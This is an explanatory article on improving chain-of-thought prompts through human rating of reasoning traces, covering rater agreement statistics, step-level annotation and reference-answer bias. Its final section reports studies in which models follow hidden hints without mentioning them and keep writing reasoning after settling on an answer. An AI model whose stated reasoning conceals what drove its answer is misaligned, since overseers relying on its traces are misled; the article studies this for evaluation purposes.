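# Refining chain-of-thought prompts with human ratings of the model's reasoning

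## What a chain-of-thought prompt is and how the revision loop works

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get better answers from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and often includes a few sample problems with their reasoning. The reasoning that the model writes is called a reasoning trace. People can read and judge these traces to find ways to improve the prompt. For example, a teacher who uses a model to mark exams may notice in the traces that it deducts points for harmless differences in spelling, and can add a sentence to the prompt telling it not to. To do this systematically, people rate a batch of traces, work out what went wrong, rewrite the prompt, check whether the new version does better, and repeat the cycle.

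Few researchers have tested that whole cycle with human raters. Most studies cover one stage of it, and many use cheaper scoring methods. Some compare the model's answers with reference labels, which are answers experts have agreed to treat as correct. Others use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores outputs in place of a person. A result found with one scoring method may not hold under another.

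### The parts of a prompt

Here is a short invented prompt for marking answers in an exam on Linux commands. Its parts resemble those of the prompts in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026).

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Mark the student's answer to the question below. Work through the answer step by step before you decide on a mark. |
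| Rubric | 1 mark: the command does what the question asks. 0.5: right command, but an option is missing or wrong. 0: wrong command. Accept any command that gives the same result. |
| Worked example | The question was how to list all files, including hidden ones, and the student wrote `ls`. Reasoning: `ls` lists files, so the command is right. Hidden files appear only with the option `-a`, which is missing. Mark: 0.5 |
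| Output format | Write your reasoning first. On the last line, write "Mark:" and the number. |

The new question and the new student's answer go at the end. A rubric is a set of written scoring criteria, and the one in the table guides the model as it marks a student's answer. People who rate the model's traces also need a rubric, which may cover other things, such as whether each step follows from the one before.

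*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, introduced the technique by adding reasoning to the sample answers that people were already putting in prompts. In one sample, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt included only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt included the working first: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to say how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 after the ordinary prompt and 9, the correct answer, after the prompt with reasoning.

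The researchers used the same eight hand-written examples for most of their maths tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models. Only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improved, while smaller ones tended to write fluent but illogical steps. The team also read traces by hand, much as raters do now. Of 50 traces with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with minor errors such as a miscalculation or one missing step, and 54% showed serious misunderstanding or incoherence. Of 50 traces with right answers, two reached them by chance.

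In one of their control experiments, the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, and models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. The order of the output therefore matters, and it is easy to get wrong. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues, for instance, had their models give the grade first and the justification second. A model with a built-in reasoning mode may have worked out the grade beforehand, but a justification written after the grade can't improve it.

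Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that the sentence "Let's think step by step" can get a model to reason in multiple steps without worked examples, as Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*.

### The loop and what it measures

Call the current prompt *p*. The loop runs as follows.

1. Run *p* on a set of *n* cases, such as 50 exam answers.
2. Sample one or more traces for each case. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good trace on one run and a bad one on the next.
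3. Have raters score the traces against a rubric, with comments if time allows.
4. Diagnose the errors: read the low-scoring traces, group the faults and guess which part of the prompt lets them happen.
5. Revise *p* into a new version.
6. Compare the two versions.
7. Keep the better one and go round again, or stop when new versions no longer bring gains or the budget runs out.

If *r*ᵢ is the rating for case *i*, the measured quality of the prompt is the mean rating:

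*m*(*p*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

The user wants to know the true quality, *q*(*p*) = E[*r*], which is the expected rating on a new case from the same source. Nobody can observe *q*(*p*) directly, and *m*(*p*) can differ from it for several reasons.

The *n* cases are only a sample. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the mean over 50 cases will typically differ from the true quality by about 1/√50, or 0.14 points. Disagreement between raters adds to the spread.

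Choosing the highest-scoring version turns this random error into an upward bias. If ten prompts have equal true quality and each is scored on its own 50 cases, the top scorer will on average come out about 0.22 points above its true quality. Revision adds another bias, because a person who has just read the failures on the tuning cases will write rules that suit those cases. Overfitting is improvement on the tuning cases that does not carry over to new ones.

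The usual remedy is to split the cases into a development set (sometimes called a validation set) and a held-out test set. People use results on the development set to revise the prompt or choose between versions. They don't use the test set to write, revise or choose a prompt, and they don't look at its results until the choice is final.

Held-out data can show that a method works less widely than earlier tests suggested. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much chain-of-thought instructions help various models. In the process, they devised a correction formula that worked well on one set of maths problems and less well on another. They held out a further benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished everything else, and the formula did not help there. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several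 Wikipedia passages, which is a different kind of task from maths, so this was a harder test than new maths problems would have been.

The definition of *q*(*p*) also depends on what counts as "the same source". *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with pairs of human graders on two computer-science exams. It tested a short preamble that told the models to mark harshly and never give partial credit for work that does not run. On the first exam, the preamble raised the average error to at least 8 marks out of 35 for 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), while two human graders differed by 2.61 marks. On the second exam, it improved seven of the 17, because they had marked too generously without it. Someone who revised a prompt using only the second exam could reasonably have adopted the preamble.

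### Changing the prompt, the model or a single answer

Revising a prompt changes the text given to the model but not the model's weights, or parameters. Developers can instead use human judgments to change the weights. Lambert (2026) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its outputs high scores.

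Training requires access to the weights and a fair amount of data, but it can go further than rewording the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues tried a simpler form, training five small open models directly on about 3,900 examples of human grading from the two exams. On students outside the training data, the average error fell from 5.54 marks to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. After training, harsh preambles raised the error by at most 0.32 marks. The advantage of a revised prompt is that anyone can read it, undo it and apply it to a model whose weights they cannot access.

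A person can also correct a single answer without changing the prompt or the weights. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) presents a system for this, called the Manual Correction System. For each problem, the system samples several traces (five in the main experiments) and measures how much their answers differ using the entropy −Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ, where *p*ₐ is the share of traces that end in answer *a*. The entropy is zero when all the traces agree, and log 3, or about 1.1, when three traces give three different answers.

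A person then looks at the 40% of problems with the highest entropy, takes the most probable trace for each, and modifies, adds or deletes individual steps. In one trace the model had written 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 303, and the person corrected the result to 383. The model receives the corrected steps and gives a final answer. With this help, GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic problems with known answers rose by an average of 4.68 percentage points. The prompt, written by Wei and colleagues, did not change, so the model is as likely as before to get a similar sum wrong without a person's correction. The corrections would enter the loop only if someone turned them into a new instruction or worked example.

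In *Context Over Compute*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also worked on single outputs. They took 50 questions and answers from behavioural job interviews and had GPT-4o-mini improve each answer in two ways. In one, the model rewrote the answer by itself over five rounds. In the other, a person first answered probing questions with details from real experience, and the model worked these in. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings rose by 0.58 with the automated method and by 0.64 with the human details, a difference well within chance (p = 0.705). GPT-4o-mini also gave the ratings, so they are weak evidence of what a human interviewer would think. Participants' confidence rose from 3.16 to 4.16 on a five-point scale. But the details they supplied were specific to one candidate, so they would be useless in a prompt for the next.

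### What chain-of-thought instructions still add

*To CoT or not to CoT?*, a review of over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that asking a model to reason before answering brought large gains mainly in maths and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

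Many newer models also reason without being asked, which makes the effect of the instruction hard to measure. Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy with the instruction to its accuracy when asked for only the answer. Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open-weight models still wrote long answers a third of the time, even when explicitly told not to show any working. So they added a stricter comparison, where they wrote the start of the model's answer and cut it off after 16 tokens, or a few words.

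The most accurate model in their study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 competition maths problems with known answers, "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the cut-off answers, but by only 2.7 points over simply asking for an answer. Written reasoning still helped this model a lot, but it did most of that reasoning without being told to. Cutting a reply short can itself disturb a model, so the 16.0 points don't measure only the benefit of reasoning. On a set of logic and language tasks, the instruction still added 8.0 points over simply asking for an answer.

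The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users cannot switch this off. Developers' advice has also shifted away from step-by-step prompting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the outcome, the success criteria and the shape of the output, and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. That exception applies where raters score the steps, because the path is then part of what the user wants.

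Worked examples also matter less than they used to, at least in maths. In tests on problems with known answers, Cheng and colleagues noticed that the usual scoring script took the last number in each output. Models without examples often put their answer in a box, which the script did not check. With the script corrected, recent models mostly did as well or better without examples. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still reasoned better with examples.

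Recent models do copy the form of examples, though. When Ariel and colleagues gave models prompts containing five maths problems with answers but no reasoning, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average. Anthropic recommends three to five varied examples and says they are among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure.

Scoring essays differs from solving sums because a model cannot work out for itself where a particular set of graders draws the line between a 3 and a 4. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) includes a test of Llama 4 on two essay questions. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference scores and 0 for chance. Without its three examples, the model's QWK fell from 0.638 to 0.508 on one question and from 0.663 to 0.503 on the other.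 Replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one lowered QWK less, to 0.561 and 0.543.

The evidence on rubrics is mixed. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 exam answers. Adding the instructors' rubric, which lists common mistakes and deductions for each question, raised agreement for every model. For GPT 5.2, weighted kappa rose from 0.767 to 0.845, compared with 0.948 among the instructors. The rubric may not account for the whole gain, because the paper's description and its printed prompts differ on whether the version without the rubric included the correct answer. *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) found the opposite for essays from IELTS, an English-language test, where removing the detailed descriptions of the official criteria raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.485 to 0.566.

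One possible explanation for both results is that the model probably already knew the public IELTS criteria, whereas no model could guess how many points a particular instructor takes off for a missing option. *RubricRefine* (2026) offers some support for this from prompts for models that operate software tools. Removing the rules on the exact form of each tool call, which a model can hardly infer from a description, lowered both tested models' benchmark scores. Removing the rules on which tool to choose lowered the weaker GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.158 and the stronger GPT-4o's by a negligible 0.012.

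It is hard to predict which prompt contents will help a given model. In the study by Habibullah and colleagues, removing the reference solution from the prompt reduced the accuracy of Google's Flash-Lite model against the human graders by about 0.8 marks. The same change improved Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy by 3.12 marks on one exam and slightly reduced it on the other.

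## How raters score a reasoning trace and how far they agree

A rater can give a whole trace one grade or judge each step separately. Judging each step makes it easier to find the fault in a prompt, but it takes more time, and raters may disagree about individual steps. If two competent raters disagree about whether a step is wrong, only one of them may see a new instruction to prevent it as an improvement.

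### Five ways to score a trace

In the invented exam-marking prompt, the question asks for a command that lists all files, including hidden ones. This time the student wrote `ls -l`. The option `-l` adds details such as file size but does not show hidden files, so the answer deserves 0.5 marks. The model reasons in three steps: (1) `ls` lists files, (2) `-l` includes the hidden ones, (3) so the command does what the question asks. It gives the answer 1 mark.

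| Scoring unit | What a rater might record | What the person revising the prompt learns |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 2 out of 5 | The trace is poor, for unknown reasons |
| Separate criteria on a scale | Clarity 5, use of the rubric 4, accuracy 1 | The writing is fine and the facts are not |
| Verdict on each step | Step 1 right, steps 2 and 3 wrong | Every place where the reasoning fails |
| First false step | Step 2 | Where the reasoning first goes wrong, but nothing about later faults |
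| Choice between two traces | Prefers the trace from another version of the prompt | Which version did better on this case, though both may be bad |

An overall grade for each trace is quick to give and is enough for comparing two prompts by their mean ratings. But when the grades are low, someone still has to reread the traces to find out what to change. One compromise is to score every trace on a few criteria and go through only the low-scoring traces step by step.

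Raters who judge each step need a rule for errors that follow from earlier ones. Step 3 in the example is false only because step 2 is, so one rater may count two errors and another may count one. Asking raters for the first false step instead avoids this problem.

### Scoring separate criteria

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, used criterion scores to compare three prompts. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 write a trace with each prompt for each of 200 records from a fertility clinic. One prompt had no worked examples, another had five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and the third had six examples with detailed reasoning that doctors had picked to cover the main types of treatment.

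The model received the patient's data and the clinic's diagnosis and treatment plan, and had to write the reasoning that connects them. The ratings therefore measure how well it explained a known decision, which may be easier than reaching one.

Two fertility doctors, each with over ten years' experience, scored all 600 traces from 1 to 5 on three criteria. They first scored 10 cases together and discussed their differences. After that they worked separately, in different random orders, without knowing which prompt had produced which trace. These were their average scores:

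| Prompt | Logic and clarity | Use of key information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Five random examples, brief reasoning | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| Six selected examples, detailed reasoning | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 |

The selected examples beat both alternatives on every criterion (p < 0.001). The random examples improved clarity and the use of information but made no significant difference to clinical accuracy. This suggests that these brief examples made the traces read better without making them more correct, a difference that is useful when revising a prompt and that an overall grade would have hidden. The paper's abstract omits it and says the random examples gave no significant improvement.

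The selected examples were more numerous, more detailed and more varied than the random ones, so the study can't show which of these differences helped.

Even a separate accuracy score does not identify the missing knowledge. In one case, a couple needed genetic testing of their embryos. This requires ICSI, a procedure in which a single sperm is injected into each egg, because other sperm could contaminate the DNA test. In the traces from the first two prompts, the model concluded that ICSI was unnecessary because the man's semen was normal. From a low accuracy score, the reviser would know to look for a medical error, but would need a doctor's comment to write a new instruction or example.

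The two doctors' scores were within one point of each other for 88% to 100% of traces, depending on the prompt and criterion. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most scores were 4 or 5, and two people who use only those scores will always be within a point of each other, even if they pick at random. The main text reports no kappa, which would correct for chance agreement. The comparison between prompts is still fairly sound. The doctors did not know which prompt had produced each trace, so random disagreement between them would make differences between prompts harder to detect but would not favour any prompt.

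Liu and colleagues also gave the same criteria to an LLM judge, GPT-4o. Its average scores for all three prompts fell between 3.96 and 4.00 on every criterion, so they did not reflect the differences that the doctors saw.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

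Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, or the share of traces that both raters scored the same, and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each score. Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 traces:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

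Two raters agree on 80 of 100 traces, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each rater passes 70% of the traces. By chance, both would pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the traces and both would fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means the raters achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Someone revising a prompt mostly reads the failed traces, and the raters agree less on those. At least one rater failed 40 traces, but both failed only 20 of these, so half of the reported failures are in dispute. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of models that reason about audio recordings, found even more disagreement when pairs of people checked the same traces for hallucination, or invented content. At least one person reported it in 26% of cases, and both did in only 5%.

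Ordinary kappa treats a 1 against a 5 as no worse than a 4 against a 5. For scores on a scale, researchers often use QWK, which weights each disagreement by the square of the gap:

QWK = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of traces to which one rater gave score *i* and the other gave *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Two related measures are Fleiss' kappa, for three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing scores.

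Raters can agree well overall but disagree about one part of a trace. In *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two neuroradiologists graded 60 steps from models' interpretations of brain scans. Their agreement (QWK) was 0.821 overall. It was 0.94 for steps that described how a finding had changed between scans, but only 0.31 for the final summary, which has to combine all the earlier findings. These last two figures are rough because there were only ten steps of each type. Still, a reviser would have good reason to trust the raters' complaints about the descriptions more than those about the summaries.

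### When raters agree and kappa is near zero

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly all scores are the same. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could spot money laundering in networks of bank transactions. One language-technology researcher and two anti-money-laundering practitioners rated 28 of the models' reasoning traces on several pass-or-fail checks.

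In one check, three raters judged whether each trace mentioned features of the transaction network. All three passed 27 of the 28 traces, and two passed the other one. Fleiss' kappa was −0.01, slightly below the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa is low despite the raters' near-total agreement because 83 of their 84 scores were passes, which puts chance agreement at (83/84)² + (1/84)² = 0.9765. Observed agreement in Fleiss' kappa is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the traces. All pairs agreed on 27 traces and one pair in three agreed on the last, which gives (27 + 1/3) / 28 = 0.9762. Kappa is therefore (0.9762 − 0.9765) / (1 − 0.9765), or about −0.01. With only one failing score, nobody can tell whether these raters would agree on what a failure looks like.

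The other checks were no easier to interpret:

- **Naming types of laundering.** Every rater passed every trace. Chance agreement was 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.
- **Citing signs of laundering in the network.** Kappa was 0.10, and this time the disagreement was real. The researcher passed 54% of traces and the practitioners 96% and 68%. The researcher failed traces that had cleared an illegal transaction, while the practitioners gave credit for the signs whatever the verdict.
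- **Reaching the right conclusion.** Kappa was a perfect 1.00, but only because the team had replaced all three people's scores with the output of one automatic check.

*Long Listening Thoughts* reports kappas near zero both where raters usually agreed and where they agreed only half the time. Raters agreed on 88% to 97% of cases for several criteria that nearly every trace met, such as whether the reasoning was valid. When they chose which of two traces reasoned better, they agreed 50% of the time, with a kappa of −0.09. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Overall, the raters preferred the longer, continued trace in 65% of cases, but a second rater would often have chosen the other trace.

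It therefore helps to report raw agreement and each rater's pass rate alongside kappa. Adding more bad traces to the sample can also help, but only if the criterion covers what is wrong with them. Nitarach and colleagues chose 21 of their 28 traces from cases where the model's answer was wrong, and almost all of these still passed the first two checks. Criteria that nearly every trace meets can't guide a revision, even if the raters agree on them.

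### Finding the first false step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tried to find the exact point where reasoning goes wrong. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro work in numbered steps through physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Annotators then looked for the first step that made a false claim about the problem, the physics, the maths or the trace's own earlier reasoning.

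The team began with a pilot to see which judgements people could make reliably. The lead author marked up nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently scored 18 other traces. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 |
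| Which step is the first false one, within one step | 0.643 |
| Which step is the first false one, exactly | 0.434 |

These are raw agreement rates, and converting them to kappas depends on how common errors were. A rate of 0.859 would correspond to a kappa of 0.72 if both annotators found errors in half of the traces, but only 0.22 if both found errors in 90%.

Annotators had also judged whether each trace was coherent and what type of error it contained. They gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of cases, and two error types accounted for 74.5% of the error-type answers. The team dropped both fields. Anyone designing a rating form can easily run the same kind of check to find questions that waste raters' time.

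The biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. The team decided that trying and abandoning an approach is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. They also gave annotators a boundary case in which step 2 has an object falling from a height of 2*R* instead of the *R* given in the problem, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The first false step is still step 2.

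For the main study, physicists annotated 174 of 237 traces. Separately, two language models annotated all 237 through a structured debate. The human and AI labels agreed on whether the answer was correct for 95.6% of traces and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. Where both labels marked a false step, they marked the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random picks. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing the source of each label. In the final labels, 130 traces had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite an error.

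Doctors also found answers easy to judge in an earlier study, *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). They agreed on 97% to 99% of diagnoses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with kappas of 0.93 to 0.98. The study also examined 100 of GPT-4's explanations and found false logic in 65% of those with a wrong diagnosis and 18% of those with a right one.

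The first false step may not be the one worth fixing. In the boundary case, an instruction to copy the height correctly would not fix the mistake in step 7. Of the 24 errors in right-answer traces, only two undermined the argument for the answer. The rest were in explorations or passages that the model later repaired, in side remarks, or in slightly inaccurate calculations that didn't affect the result. Yeadon and colleagues chose the first false step because they expected people to agree even less about which step had caused a wrong answer.

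The cause of an error may be easier to find when annotators can start from a visible failure, such as an error message, which a wrong answer to a physics problem doesn't provide. *CodeTracer* (2026) covers AI agents that write and run software. Annotators started from a failed test and worked backwards through the decisions that led to it until they reached the earliest one responsible. Two people independently annotated 15% of the runs, and kappa for the responsible step was 0.73.

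### Checking each step against a source

Agreement on individual steps can be high when raters have a text to check them against. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, collected traces from ten models that had to answer questions using only the passages in the prompt. Annotators marked a step as faithful if the passages supported every claim in it, directly or by valid deduction. (Researchers also call a trace faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer, which these labels do not measure.)

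Four annotators trained on the error categories and worked in two pairs. The members of each pair labelled every step independently, and a fifth person resolved their disagreements after talking to both. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the error type. The finished set has 437 traces with 2,044 steps.

Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three LLM judges disagreed, so easy cases are unlikely to explain the high agreement. But each pair first decided whether a trace was suitable for the task, which may have removed some of the most confusing ones.

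Several things probably explain why these annotators did so much better than the physicists. They could point to a sentence in the passage, while a physicist may have to redo a derivation. They judged each step separately and did not have to pick one step. Their traces were also shorter, averaging under five steps, while traces with a wrong answer in the physics study had a median of 12.5 steps.

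The error types also worked better than those in the physics pilot, perhaps because Pham and colleagues derived them from actual mistakes. They had a language model describe what was wrong with over 30,000 steps, grouped the descriptions by similarity, and merged the groups by hand into eight categories. One category is the overreaching claim, as when a passage said that almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas and the model concluded that every advance does. A reviser who sees many errors of this type has a much better idea of what to add to the prompt than one with only a list of bad steps.

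Judging each step also revealed errors that checking only the final answers would have missed. About half (49.5%) of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

### Should raters see the correct answer?

Showing raters the correct answer saves them time. If the model got it wrong, they know there is an error somewhere and only have to find it. But they may check the reasoning less carefully when the model's answer is right.

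Yeadon and colleagues had eight LLM judges read the 237 physics traces and report whether each contained an error and where it started. In one condition, the judges saw no reference answer. In another, they saw the reference answer with a warning that it was unverified. In a third, they were told that the reference answer was known to be correct, but also that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

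The judges' average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty traces they flagged and the share of sound traces they passed, was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the verified one. But the verified answer helped them catch errors only where the model had got the answer wrong, and they flagged 29.9 percentage points more of those traces. For the 24 traces that had an error but reached the right answer, the change was −8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). A rule that compared the model's answer with the verified one and ignored the reasoning would have achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the judges' average in any of these conditions.

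The team then gave seven of the judges false reference answers while keeping the traces the same. For 82 traces that ended in a wrong answer, they presented that answer as the correct one. The share of traces the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 instances, a judge had located the exact error without a reference answer. In 98 of those, the same judge passed the trace when given the matching false answer.

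Conversely, flagging rose by 58.0 points when the team paired 50 sound traces with a wrong reference answer. In 82.9% of the new flags, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the study's labels marked no error. More capable judges were also affected. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate judge without a reference answer, flagging 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces, but it flagged only 19.2% when given a false reference answer that matched the trace's answer.

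This experiment used no human raters, so it doesn't measure how much the reference answer would sway a person. People may be swayed similarly, because they too will find it easier to compare two answers than to check twelve steps of physics. But an expert might rework the problem and notice that the reference answer is wrong. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign human raters to see the answer or not, and compare how many known errors each group found.

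The human labels in these studies don't settle the matter either, because they were produced with access to the answer. Pham and colleagues' annotators saw the correct answer on screen while they worked. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this access in the physics study may have hidden subtle errors in traces with a right answer.

A cautious approach is to have people rate the reasoning first, record their verdict, and then show them the answer. Yeadon and colleagues tried this order with LLM judges. After seeing the answer, the judges newly flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed before, but only 18.0% of the faulty traces with a right answer. They also withdrew some correct flags. If people behave at all similarly, the first verdict is worth keeping alongside the second.

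Reference answers need checking too. The team closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

### What raises agreement

Few studies have tested ways of improving agreement one at a time, but several show where it comes from.

Clear definitions help raters agree when the traces contain features of the categories being defined, but not when those features are missing. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators sorted traces by whether the model had reasoned with formal logic or in an everyday way. After they relabelled the traces under a revised scheme, kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for a model trained to reason at length, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for models without that training. The money-laundering raters had a simpler problem, which one sentence in the rubric might have fixed by saying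 whether a wrong verdict should affect the score for citing signs.

Practice cases reveal such gaps before the real scoring starts, as the physics pilot did with exploratory reasoning. The practice set should include hard cases. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a pilot in which an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 91% of traces from one benchmark. That figure came from only 23 easy traces and did not hold up in a larger study, where two annotators labelled 500 traces using written examples of every label.

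Raters should score independently before they discuss anything, or their agreement means little. The annotators in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) trained together until they reached a consensus, which is good preparation, but they then corrected pre-filled labels. If two annotators both leave a label unchanged, they may agree with it or may not have checked it carefully. Lan and colleagues' two neuroradiologists worked separately, but one of them rescored the steps after the team had finalised the rubric. The QWK of 0.821 comes from those later scores, so it measures agreement under a settled rubric and is weak evidence of how well a first draft would work.

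Discussion between raters is most useful after the team has measured agreement. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which classifies the role of each part of a trace, two annotators labelled each trace independently, and Krippendorff's alpha for those labels was above 0.8. The annotators then discussed their differences and used them to improve the guidelines and definitions. One person had already divided the traces into parts, which removed one possible source of disagreement. The annotators still disagreed about a sentence that noted that a point was a midpoint and then proposed using the midpoint formula, which one labelled as reasoning and another as planning.

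The team also drew on these discussions for examples to give an LLM annotator, and raters' disagreements can supply examples for a chain-of-thought prompt in the same way. If discussion changes the raters' standards, they need to rescore earlier traces before comparing them with later ones.

Adjudication, where another person decides the disputed cases, gives the reviser one label to work with but does not make the original raters more reliable. In the physics study, the lead author's decision set the label for 16 of the 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained an error, the ones that mattered most for the main question. The original scores are worth keeping next to the final ones, because a fault that two people found independently is a better reason to change a prompt than one that a third person had to confirm.

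## Why a highly rated trace may not show how the model reached its answer

Raters can agree that every step of a trace is right and still not know what produced the answer. In the invented exam, suppose the model gives the answer `ls` 0.5 marks, reasoning that the command is right but lacks the option `-a` for hidden files. The steps are valid, and most teachers would find them persuasive. But raters can't tell from this trace whether the model gives half marks to every one-word answer. If it does, the steps had no effect on the mark, and the model would also give 0.5 to `pwd`, a perfect answer to a question about showing the current folder.

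| Property | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does each step follow from the question, the rubric and the earlier steps? | A competent rater checks the steps |
| Persuasiveness | Do people believe the answer after reading the trace? | Ask readers |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect what produced the answer? | Experiment on the model |

An overall grade can mix validity with persuasiveness, and neither guarantees faithfulness.

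### How researchers test faithfulness

One test is to insert a hint in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it. In the exam prompt, a tester could add that another teacher gave the answer full marks. If the marks rise but the traces never mention the other teacher, the traces leave out something that affected the marks. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a bias in the prompt and justify the answer on other grounds. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that when later reasoning models used a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. This test only reveals influences that the tester has thought of.

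Another test is to cut or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by making models answer early and by removing steps. Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence at a time in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). In one of their medical questions, a man with bladder cancer develops ringing in the ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus wrote that hearing damage after chemotherapy points to the drug cisplatin, and that cisplatin binds to DNA, so the answer is D. It still answered D when they removed either sentence.

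That result is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored both sentences, relied on the one that was left, or worked the answer out again from the question. A changed answer can also mislead. When Basu and Chakraborty gave OpenAI's o4-mini a single sentence of its reasoning about a film review, its verdict matched the original only 1.6% of the time. With two possible verdicts, guesses would match about half the time, so many of the replies probably contained no usable verdict. This casts doubt on the paper's finding that o4-mini is unusually faithful.

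Researchers who can read a model's internal state have a further option, which is to track when it settles on an answer.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked nine open-weight models on seven sets of problems with known answers. After each step of a trace, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer. They took a probability above 0.3 as a sign that the model had settled on that answer, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

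On average, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended heavily on the task, from 91.4% for one model on a logic benchmark to 4.4% for another on a planning benchmark. Of the mismatches that the team's software flagged, 58.0% were steps where the probability barely moved, which suggests that the model had settled and was still writing. (This is a share of the mismatches, not of all steps.)

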